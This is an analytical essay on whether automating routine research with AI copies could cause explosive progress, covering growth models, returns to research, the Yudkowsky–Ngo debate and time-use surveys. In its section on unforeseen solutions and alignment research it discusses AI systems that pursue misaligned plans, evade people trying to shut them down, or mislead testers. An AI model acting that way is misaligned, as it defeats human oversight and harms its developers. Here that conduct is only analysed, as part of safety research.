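Even without bottlenecks between tasks, a thousand times as many researchers might not make a thousand times as much progress. A company that duplicates a car factory gets at least twice as many cars. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, apart from catching mistakes, because everyone can use a design once somebody has written it down. More researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful work and combine the results.

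Growth models usually account for duplicated research effort with a fixed exponent below one, such as the 0.75 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that under this rule, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install and test them, and use the results to choose the next ones.

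Trammell therefore adds a separate quantity, parallelization technology, to the model. It covers whatever lets people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time and recombine them. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example, and a simulator that let engineers test many factory layouts at once would be another. In his model, research effort equals the supply of researchers or the capacity to use them in parallel, whichever is scarcer. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but that could change if AI made them abundant within a few years.

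After AI takes over all research, growth depends on how quickly this capacity improves. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, growth explodes as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

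Trammell argues that AI research cannot avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once. If each of a model's 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all would require a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. In real experiments, some computations must also wait for earlier ones to finish. And a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

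Trammell expects that automating research will probably still cause an explosion, and he thinks these limits may not even delay it. AI copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. He also mentions gains that don't depend on numbers, since copies might develop better research taste or think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies that do only routine work would not have better taste, and diversity helps little when everyone follows the same method. The limits on dividing work therefore matter more for the claim about routine labor than for AI in general.

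Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

### Automation that outruns the bottleneck

The most direct reply to the weak-link argument is that the weak links need not last. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) modeled an economy in which progress in one area of research helps the others. Bazzichi and colleagues report that growth in this model can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, stress that the result holds in principle, for fast automation of both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate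 or how much those tasks would slow progress.

Tadepalli works out a similar race for AI software alone, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do. If AI labor on all the other tasks were unlimited, total research effort could reach at most

L × h^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the human research workforce and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is L / h². Each time AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks, the limit rises fourfold. The limit can therefore keep rising without AI ever doing everything, as long as the human share keeps shrinking. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether each round of research shrinks that share enough to pay for the next, more difficult round.

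A falling human share is not enough for an explosion, because chips have to do the work that people give up. If AI could do ever more tasks but better software didn't reduce the computing power it needed, the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires fast progress both in the range of tasks AI can do and in how much research a given stock of chips supports, and that very fast progress in one cannot make up for progress that is too slow in the other.

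This reply depends on the human share shrinking without end, and the claim about routine labor gives no reason to expect that. If a fifth of research tasks can never be routine, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 25 times the effort of the human workforce alone. That enormous increase would come only once, so progress would jump and then slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Automation can escape this limit permanently only if AI goes on to do work that today's researchers would not call routine.

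### The returns to research

Much of the debate about AI research concerns what would happen if AI did all of it, including the inventive part. Researchers summarize the answer in a single number, the returns to research effort, or r. Chan and colleagues define it with an equation much like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse used:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research labor, and c is a constant. As in the earlier equation, λ allows for duplication and β for ideas becoming harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ / β.

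Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort E rises in proportion to software quality A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Whether growth speeds up depends on r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If r is above one, each improvement makes the next come faster, and if it is below one, growth slows down. If r is exactly one, growth is steady, because each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same amount of time.

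Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. They find that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

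The estimates are very uncertain. The three 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above one. Tadepalli lists other published results, including a central estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. His own estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The average that Chan and colleagues use also has an oddly high λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6. If researchers duplicated each other's work, progress would less than double. Tadepalli's model rules out λ above one. If λ were one and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take almost two years instead of a year and a half. The high λ may mean that the estimates attribute to researchers some progress that had another source. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew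 quickly over the same years and that some software improvements help only at large scale, which would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

They also give two reasons why r might be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Counting researchers might also understate the effect of smarter AI, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The second reason doesn't support the case for a transformation driven by AI copies doing routine work.

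### Why the present feedback may be too weak

AI does not yet do all AI research, so r cannot be used to determine what is happening now. Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the strengths of these links exceeds one.

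They estimate the return to research effort by comparing growth rates. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the quantity of research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. On a suitable scale, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5%. The remaining link, from capability to research productivity, would therefore have to be stronger than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

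The evidence on that link is very thin. Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models, released more than a year apart and 16 points apart on the index. When the earlier model came out, researchers had no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, below the threshold. A rate of 15% would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and faster engineering raises total research output by less because engineering is only part of the work. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

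The threshold is about as uncertain as the evidence. One cited estimate, counting every kind of software progress, has algorithms improving tenfold a year. The same formula then gives a threshold of only about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. Another estimate, 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, raises the threshold to about 18%. Spending on AI labor for research has also grown very quickly in the past year. If research inputs are growing more than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

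Cunningham and colleagues also find weak links inside AI research. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them, it can at most halve the computing power that training needs. AI progress could therefore speed up for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They think a spurt is most likely in work where people can check results with little effort. This is often true of routine work, so copies doing such work might produce a large burst of progress that later fades.

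### Which numbers are measurements

| Quantity | Value used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between research tasks | 0.5 (Jones), 0.61 (Tadepalli) | Jones relies on data about research teams; Tadepalli takes his from another model and tries values from 0 to 0.83 |
| Share of research spending that is not on labor | One-third | Official statistics, which also count buildings and materials |
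| Share of research tasks that machines do now | One-half | Assumption |
| Growth of research staff at AI companies | Two- to threefold a year | Headcounts, which include people who are not researchers |
| Improvement in AI algorithms | 1.5- to tenfold a year | Competing estimates for different scales and different parts of the software |
| Effect of better models on research output | 9% per index point | Staff members' own reports |
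| Capacity to do research in parallel | None | Nobody has measured it |

Some of the missing numbers would be easier to obtain than others. Jones suggests dividing a research project into many small tasks, recording which ones AI does reliably and more cheaply than people, and varying the inputs to see how strongly the tasks depend on one another. PaperBench, a 2025 test, came close to the first part by breaking the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that people could grade separately. The best AI system of the time replicated 21% of the work. But replicating a finished paper is more routine than doing the original research, so such a test would overstate how much of research AI can do.

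Tadepalli tried to find out which of the unknowns matters most for AI research. He used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to estimate how quickly the human share of tasks is shrinking. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Assuming that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That is much faster than an explosion requires in his central case, but the amount of research that a given stock of chips supports is growing only just fast enough.

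He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns against reading this share as a probability. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest improvement in chip use led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of improvement in chip use would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. AI companies could help by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much these companies spend running AI for research.

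## The case that transformation needs solutions nobody anticipated

Economists who study weak links ask how much faster known work could go. Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI argue instead that known work could not change the world decisively at any speed. If it could, they say, people would already have done it.

### An act that people could perform today

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo held an online discussion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and alignment, the problem of getting such systems to do what people intend. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, as he has long warned. Ngo, who worked on plans for governing AI, was more hopeful.

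Yudkowsky expected that, in the best case, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they could choose not to make it dangerously powerful. After that, so many others would have it that one of them would scale it up until it destroyed the world. Someone would have to prevent this during that interval, through what he called a pivotal act. He argued that if people could perform such an act without superhuman AI, they could do it today, and he knew of no such act. The first groups would therefore need an AI system that could do something people cannot.

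To convey the scale, he described tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He said the act he actually had in mind would be easier to do safely, but he didn't describe it. He thought AI at roughly human level would not be enough. Except for building a safe AI, he couldn't think of any sufficient act that someone barely smarter than a human could carry out. If there were one, he would have been gathering the smartest people alive to do it.

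A pivotal act is a much stranger goal than transforming the economy. The Industrial Revolution took generations, and nobody had a two-year deadline to stop other people from doing something. So Yudkowsky could be right that no pivotal act is possible by known methods, even if abundant routine work could transform society.

### Why unforeseen solutions are hard to check

The argument matters to Yudkowsky because he thinks the danger comes from how hard a plan is to find. A one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world is safe but useless. A plan that would work has to be one people haven't found, so the AI has to search a vast range of possible actions and understand a lot about how the world would respond. If its aims differ from its developers' aims, it could find a plan that works but harms them. They would have trouble noticing, since they couldn't have come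 up with the plan themselves.

Having people carry out the plan does not solve this. Yudkowsky pointed out that if an AI designs a DNA sequence, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends it to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, added that a plan that works in a wide range of circumstances must have ways around obstacles, which could include people who try to shut the AI down or change its course.

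Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. He thought that if a machine-readable proof of one difficult theorem would save the world, a system might find it by memorizing a great many shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. This is close to the claim that abundant routine labor can make up for a lack of insight. It would also be much safer, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. He said he would immediately switch to this line of research if he knew of a pivotal act that required only proving theorems.

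Ngo and Yudkowsky say science is harder because people have to judge the results, and because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and often devise experiments to distinguish between them.

### When people know how but have too little time

Yudkowsky's inference leaves out the amount of work needed. People may know how to do something but be unable to do it now because they have too few trained workers, too little money or too little time. Suppose a project needs three million years of skilled work. Ten thousand specialists would take 300 years and, at $200,000 a year each, cost $600 billion. If AI copies could do the work for a hundredth of the price, it would cost $6 billion.

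Speed matters too. If a project requires 40 years of thinking in which each step depends on the last, no number of people could finish it within Yudkowsky's two years. Copies that think thirty times as fast could finish it in 16 months if they never had to wait for an experiment.

He also argued that the kind of ability matters more than the amount. For people in the 16th century, making one mRNA vaccine was as impossible as making a hundred million. This argument holds when nobody has the method, but it doesn't apply to work that people know how to do but cannot afford.

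The inference still has some force. Rich governments could pay six hundred billion dollars, a low price for human survival, so if that much known work were enough, they could already buy it. But people would pay only if they believed in the danger and found the plan acceptable, and Yudkowsky himself said that no sufficient act is politically acceptable. The lack of any attempt is therefore weak evidence that no such act exists, and the argument rests mostly on his own failure to think of one.

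Ngo offered two candidates. AI might help monitor every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might produce arguments and demonstrations frightening enough to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky replied that the second amounted to superhuman manipulation, one of the worst abilities to try to make safe. He said countries would not accept enough monitoring for the first to work, and asked why people weren't already doing it if it was possible, since AI seemed to contribute so little to it.

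Monitoring large AI projects would mean reading the records of every one, which is routine work for a great many inspectors. Cheap AI copies would help a lot, but they could start only once governments gave them access. In a later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), the researcher Carl Shulman said that the treaty against biological weapons had no provisions for verification because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons. Verification worked for nuclear and chemical weapons. If he is right, governments' interest mattered more than the supply of inspectors.

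### Filling the gaps that AI leaves

Ngo also doubted that AI would go suddenly from modest effects to decisive ones. He argued that people will do whatever AI can't at any given point, so its impact should grow without many sharp jumps. He thought human culture had been a sharp jump only because people had no other intelligent species to learn it from.

Yudkowsky partly agreed. For a similar reason, he expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Before then, AI would do one thing that people do worse or can't do at all, and companies would build businesses around it in which people still did most of the work. They would take their profits without trying "whole new things" that depend on many different abilities people lack. Companies would also prefer lightly regulated products such as AI companions to building houses or practicing medicine.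 He said GDP could already double if the law let people build houses and hire freely, and early AI might make it quadruple, but AI would not change the law.

He gave no calculation for these figures. If the economy did quadruple over twenty years, it would grow by about 7% a year, more than twice its recent pace but far below Davidson's 30%. So part of his objection to a large economic effect is that people will not permit it, which is different from saying that routine work couldn't produce it.

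The part about AI doing one thing at a time holds up less well today. In 2021, he was thinking of systems like AlphaFold, which do a single task. A language model that can do a thousand known tasks could let a company combine them into a business that nobody could have staffed before, even if each task is ordinary. But Ngo's reply also has a weakness, because if people have to fill the gaps, their time limits how much the whole can grow, as in Benjamin Jones's calculations.

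### Many shallow thoughts or one deep one

Yudkowsky also considered whether a scientist could replace one deep thought an hour with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute. He would be very surprised if this worked, though he couldn't absolutely rule it out. He thought science consists of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and a few very deep ones, and that it stalls if any are missing. The deep ones include finding new ways to represent a question, working out which questions to ask and discarding generalizations that had worked before. AlphaFold could not invent or use the concepts needed to design tiny machines.

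He argued against quantity by pointing to universities that publish enormous numbers of papers but, in his opinion, make little real progress. He thought that real science passes from mentor to student and that money can't quickly reproduce it. He offered no data. Ngo observed that this view makes the disagreement hard to test, since favorable reviews of AI-written papers would not convince someone who distrusts the reviewers.

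They also disagreed about engines. Ngo suggested that a car has thousands of parts that each do something specific, and that deep principles were not crucial to building early engines. Yudkowsky replied that engineers couldn't get steam engines to work until they had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Newcomen's engine was itself an invention, though, so the example doesn't show that known methods are enough either. It supports a middle view, that people can reach solutions nobody anticipated by trying things out, without a deep theory. Ngo had similarly said that people could improve spears and plows by tinkering, but that nobody would reach relativity that way. Abundant routine labor could do a great deal of tinkering, provided somebody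 has defined what to vary and how to tell whether it worked.

### Alignment research

Ngo's preferred pivotal act was to have AI systems make progress on alignment research faster than people can. He expected AI to become far better than people at understanding the world before it became far better at seeking power. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research would require AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he thought even more dangerous than designing tiny machines. The plan also seemed circular, because an AI that could safely solve alignment would already have to be aligned.

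Others hope, more modestly, that many copies of an AI could do ordinary machine-learning research, such as training models and running variations of an experiment, without having any interesting ideas. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, involves a lot of programming, so copies that are good at writing code and poor at everything else might still run far more experiments than people can. Some researchers guess that cheap, fast systems able to complete week-long tasks could speed up safety research five- to tenfold.

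Skeptics ask for evidence that such tasks make up a large part of the problem. By Amdahl's law, they must make up at least 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and at least 90% for a tenfold speedup, even if the copies finish instantly and take up none of the researchers' time. In practice, researchers would have to explain each experiment, catch mistakes and learn enough of the details to draw conclusions. If this takes them a tenth as long as doing the work themselves, research that is 90% routine would go 5.3 times faster instead of ten. To go ten times faster, all of it would have to be routine.

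The skeptics think the hard part is that nobody understands intelligence and goals well enough to know what a safe system would look like, and they doubt that ordinary experiments will supply that understanding. They also repeat Yudkowsky's question. If ordinary experiments would do so much for alignment, why don't funders hire every available machine-learning researcher to run them now? (People make a similar argument about AI companies, which could have hired many more engineers.)

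The optimists have a fairly good answer. Researchers cannot run many of the most useful experiments until there are powerful AI systems to study. Hiring people with little interest in safety may also be a poor way to get good safety research, and a laboratory might find it easier to direct AI copies than a whole profession. The optimists want only a partial solution, one that makes AI systems much less likely to deliberately mislead their testers, so that people can safely hand over more of the work.

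How much that would reduce the danger is uncertain. If ten independent methods each caught half of all dangerous systems, only about one dangerous system in a thousand would get past all ten. But many methods are likely to share weaknesses, so a system that gets past one would often get past the others. If funders struggle to tell good safety research from bad when people do it, they will have the same trouble when AI copies do it, and the copies could produce far more bad work that looks convincing.

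### Research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others. In what he calls empirical alignment research, researchers run experiments and see what happens, much as in normal science. People have a good record of evaluating such work, although it is harder than watching a score go up. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable test, so people mostly have to judge it by thinking about it, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good.

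Judging AI work may be harder still. Carlsmith notes that you often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to produce good research, and you rely on that when you can't check everything. You may have no such evidence about an AI system, so you depend more on checking the work itself. He would therefore start by automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, which is also where Yudkowsky saw the most hope for shallow systems. A huge amount of that automated work could then go into better ways of evaluating AI, including ways to detect systems that secretly work against their developers. Better evaluation would help people automate the conceptual research.

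Carlsmith's eventual goal is AI that does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, which goes well beyond routine work. Even his category of empirical research is broader than routine research, since an experiment nobody had thought of can still have a result everyone can check. He thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but he considers failure plausible and counts too little time, money and computing power among the serious risks.

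The plan would work best if methods that succeed on questions people can check also worked on questions they can't. AI copies could test thousands of ways to catch errors in research, but they could score these methods only on questions where somebody can establish the right answer. Using the highest-scoring methods on conceptual questions would mean trusting them where nobody has been able to test them.

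## How much research and engineering work is routine

Skeptics of automated alignment research wanted evidence that ordinary tasks make up a large part of the problem. Other fields need the same evidence, because by Amdahl's law the gain from speeding up routine work depends on its share of the total. Studies of working time usually sort hours by activity, such as writing proposals or fixing bugs, rather than by whether the work is routine or inventive, so readers have to work out the routine share from those categories.

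### Paperwork in academic science

The Federal Demonstration Partnership is a group of American federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce the paperwork attached to federal grants. It has run three surveys of the scientists who lead funded projects. The first, in 2005, invited 23,325 scientists (Rockwell 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). A little over 6,000 answered, and on average they said that administration took 42% of their project time.

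In 2012, 13,453 scientists responded, 26% of those invited. They again reported spending an average of 42% of their research time on paperwork. Proposals took 15.4% of research time, other work before the award 5.7%, administration after it 13.6% and reports 7.6%, which left 57.7% for the research itself (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014, *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*). By 2018 the paperwork share was 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week (Masucci, 2025, *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*).

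These are shares of the time professors spend on federally funded research, not of their whole week. Tenured and tenure-track faculty at Iowa State University reported working an average of 54.8 hours a week, including 21.6 on research and other scholarly work, according to Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019). If all of that research time were federally funded, 42% of it would be about 9 hours, or a sixth of the week.

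Nearly all of this paperwork is routine in the sense used here, because any experienced colleague would fill in a budget or an animal-care protocol in much the same way. Proposals are a partial exception, since somebody has to think of the project. But the scientists in the 2012 survey thought that enough administrative help would cut their paperwork only from 42% to about 31% of their time. Presumably they would still have to explain what the project needed, check the result and take responsibility for it. The scientists had human assistants in mind, and an AI system that could read all of a laboratory's files might need less explanation.

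### Software developers

For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues invited 6,000 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in the summer of 2024 to record the hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the previous five workdays. The 484 who finished (8%) spent about 12% of their time on meetings and other communication, 11% on writing new code (about four and a half hours of a 40-hour week), 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on reviewing colleagues' code. They spent the rest on activities such as testing, documentation, security work and customer support.

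Other surveys give somewhat higher figures. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the research firm IDC and a 2025 survey of 3,500 people in six countries by the software company Atlassian, both of which put coding at 16% of the week. In *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021), developers working from home during the pandemic put it at 18% and later 20%.

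*Knowledge Activation* also cites a figure of more than 60%, which counts related work such as debugging and rewriting existing code. The survey results differ by more than this wider definition can explain, because coding, debugging and code review together come to only 25% in the Microsoft survey.

Kumar and colleagues also asked developers how they would like to divide their week. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of it on new code and 15% on design, and less on meetings, customer tickets and security compliance. So AI coding tools were not built for the work developers would most like to give away, and some of that work, such as agreeing with other teams on what to build, is hard to hand over at all.

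### Reviews of medical evidence

A systematic review, in which researchers collect and judge every study on a medical question, is a purer case of routine work. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017) examined 195 published reviews from an international registry. On average, a review involved five people and took 67 weeks from its registered start to publication. The searches found from 27 to 92,020 papers, and in the median review the team kept fewer than one in a hundred.

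Those 67 weeks are elapsed time, not hours worked. Borah and colleagues cite time logs from 37 reviews by specialists at a private company, who needed a median of 1,110 hours per review, or about 28 weeks for one person working full time. If five people shared those hours equally, each would spend five or six weeks on a project that lasts more than a year. Most of the delay must therefore come from something other than the work itself. How much fast copies would help depends on the cause, because they would remove the delays that arise when reviewers have other jobs, but not the delays at journals.

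According to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, the median systematic review of animal studies was submitted to a journal after 11.5 months and published after 16.2. If the work before submission took no time, the wait of nearly five months for publication would remain, and the whole process would be about 3.4 times faster.

The work on a systematic review before submission can take much less time than usual. *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools* (Clark, Glasziou and colleagues, 2020) describes a team that finished in two weeks what usually takes about a year. This is only one review, but the team completed it before today's language models existed.

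### AI research, task by task

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes where AI research time goes, based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. It divides their work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing the results, communicating, and reading other people's work, and it summarizes which tasks seemed easiest to automate.

| Task | Example | Prospects for automation, as of 2024 |
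|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into a list of experiments | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing the first working version | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making code run efficiently at large scale | Unclear |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error and finding its cause | Easier |
| Organizing training runs | Dividing a large job among many machines | Unclear |
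| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs for signs of trouble | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Working out why a system behaved as it did | Harder |

Most of the "easier" tasks are routine, but some routine tasks are not in that group. Dividing a training job among thousands of chips follows methods that specialists know, but it is in the middle group, partly because few people have written those methods down.

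All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but these seemed to take little time. They disagreed more about how much time automation would save. In the shorter version of the report, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), one said that 60% of their time would be automated if AI could implement well-defined experiments. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". A third called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound for the next five years. By Amdahl's law, that would mean automating between 17% and 33% of the work.

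Their forecasts are now dated, since AI systems write much of the code at several AI companies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US government database of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations, gives a finer list of over sixty tasks. Epoch AI's staff used their own judgment to score each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it alone). The list doesn't include the hours spent on each task, so it can't yet supply the share of work used in Amdahl's formula.

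### The ceilings

The table shows how much faster the work could go if the listed tasks took no time at all.

| Work that becomes instant | Share of time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Grant paperwork, 2012 | 42% | 1.7 |
| Grant paperwork, 2018 | 44% | 1.8 |
| Paperwork that scientists thought helpers could remove | 11% | 1.1 |
| Microsoft developers: new code only | 11% | 1.1 |
| Microsoft developers: new code, debugging and code review | 25% | 1.3 |
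| Microsoft developers: everything except meetings and design | 82% | 5.6 |
| Coding in the broad sense | 60% | 2.5 |
| AI research, most optimistic interview | 60% | 2.5 |
| AI research, most pessimistic interview | About 3% | 1.03 |

None of these shares reaches the 90% needed for a tenfold speed-up. The highest, 82%, comes from counting every activity except meetings and design as routine. The paperwork figures are low partly because they are based on the assumption that copies can do no active research. If half of active research were also routine, the routine share in 2012 would have been 71% and the ceiling on the speed-up about 3.5.

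The ceilings are higher if more of one task can make up for less of another. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses, each ceiling is the square of Amdahl's figure, provided that people move their freed time to the remaining tasks. The AI researcher who could hand over 60% of the work could then work up to 6.25 times faster instead of 2.5. The higher ceilings don't apply to handing over paperwork, because extra paperwork can't make up for missing research.

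### What the hours leave out

Most of these shares come from people's memories or estimates of how they spend their time. Scientists who resent paperwork may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and the three surveys could agree because they share this bias. People also misjudge how long their work takes. The reviewers of animal studies expected to finish in a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5.

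Recording what people do is more reliable but harder. Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2017), in *The Work Life of Developers*, installed monitoring software on the computers of 20 developers at four companies for about 11 workdays each. This avoids errors of memory, but the sample is small, and software can record which window is open more easily than what the developer is thinking about. The paper also cites one older study in which programmers spent most of their time coding and another in which they spent most of it reading documentation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want outside groups to develop time-tracking software for AI researchers, which would at least produce comparable figures.

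Averages also hide large differences. In the pandemic survey, the standard deviation of the time spent coding was about as large as the average. The ceiling on speedup rises steeply when the share of work that can be handed over is high. If half the people in a group could hand over 10% of their work and the other half 90%, the average share would be 50%, which suggests a ceiling of 2. But the first half could work at most about 1.1 times as fast, and the second half up to 10 times as fast.

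A task's share of time is also a poor measure of its value. Medical librarians spend an average of 27 hours on each systematic review, mostly on designing the search and adapting it to different databases, according to *It takes longer than you think*. That is about 2% of the 1,110 hours in the time logs, but any trial the search misses will be left out of every later stage of the review. Choosing a research question may take even less time, and a bad choice can waste all the work that follows.

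An economist might reply that hours are a fair guide to the effect of small changes, because people who divide their time sensibly get about as much from the last hour of one activity as from the last hour of another. But this reasoning is little help in predicting what happens when an activity no longer takes people's time and they do a hundred times as much of it. It also doesn't apply to hours that people would not have chosen to spend, such as those that funders require.

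Some of the time in these surveys would also disappear because AI copies would need to communicate less than people do. Developers spend 12% of their week communicating, partly because projects are split among many people. Epoch AI makes a similar point about AI research, where a person writes a memo to summarize what an experiment showed. AI copies that could read one another's complete records might not need the memo. They would still have to coordinate, but we can't tell from the hours people work how much effort that would take.

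### Learning from dull work

Researchers can also come to understand what they are studying by doing routine work. Owen found that people move back and forth between stages. Someone writing code for an experiment may notice an odd result, suspect a cause and design another experiment to test it, and sometimes the odd result changes the whole project. The interviewee who expected to save only hours or days said that when you do something for the first time, writing it yourself and keeping track of every decision is part of doing good research.

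In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, was reading the paper charts from a new radio telescope by eye when she noticed a small smudge that looked like neither a star nor interference. It came from the first known pulsar, a spinning star that sends out regular pulses of radio waves. A clerk with a list of expected signals might have passed over it. But many surprises probably go unnoticed because nobody has time to look at all the data. A thousand copies of an AI told to report anything strange could look at all of it, which would help as long as someone had time to read the reports.

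AI saves less time if researchers have to keep up with the details of the work. If AI takes over 60% of a project but the researcher spends a third of the saved time reading the code and logs, the project goes 1.7 times as fast instead of 2.5. Skipping the reading would preserve the full speedup, but Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

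### Cheap paperwork and unwritten projects

Paperwork is the easiest place to save time, but even that saving may not last. According to Masucci, the rules affecting federally funded research in the United States increased by 172% between 2013 and 2023. An agency that knows AI systems will fill in its forms has less reason to keep them short. Proposals are a particular problem because scientists compete for a limited amount of money. If writing a proposal took a tenth as long and everyone wrote ten times as many, applicants would save no time, and reviewers, who are mostly scientists, would have ten times as much to read. Funding agencies could avoid this by limiting the number of applications.

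Time diaries can also understate how much research and engineering work is routine, because they leave out projects that nobody starts because labor is too expensive, and those projects are probably the most routine.

Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, used to aim to update each review every two years. Borah and colleagues note that it now prioritizes the most clinically important ones. If an update took half as long as a new review, keeping ten thousand reviews up to date on the old schedule would take about 1,400 people working full time. They would use methods that reviewers already know.

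The value of such missing work is hard to estimate. If a funder turned down a $100,000 project, it was probably worth less than that to the funder, so the funder would gain less than $100,000 if the project became almost free. But a medical review mainly benefits patients, who don't pay for it, so it could be worth far more to them than any funder was willing to spend.

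## Whether research judgment is the scarce input

Many people who doubt that routine labor could transform science think the scarce input is good judgment, which they call research taste. If they are right, abundant routine labor would mostly produce more poorly chosen experiments.

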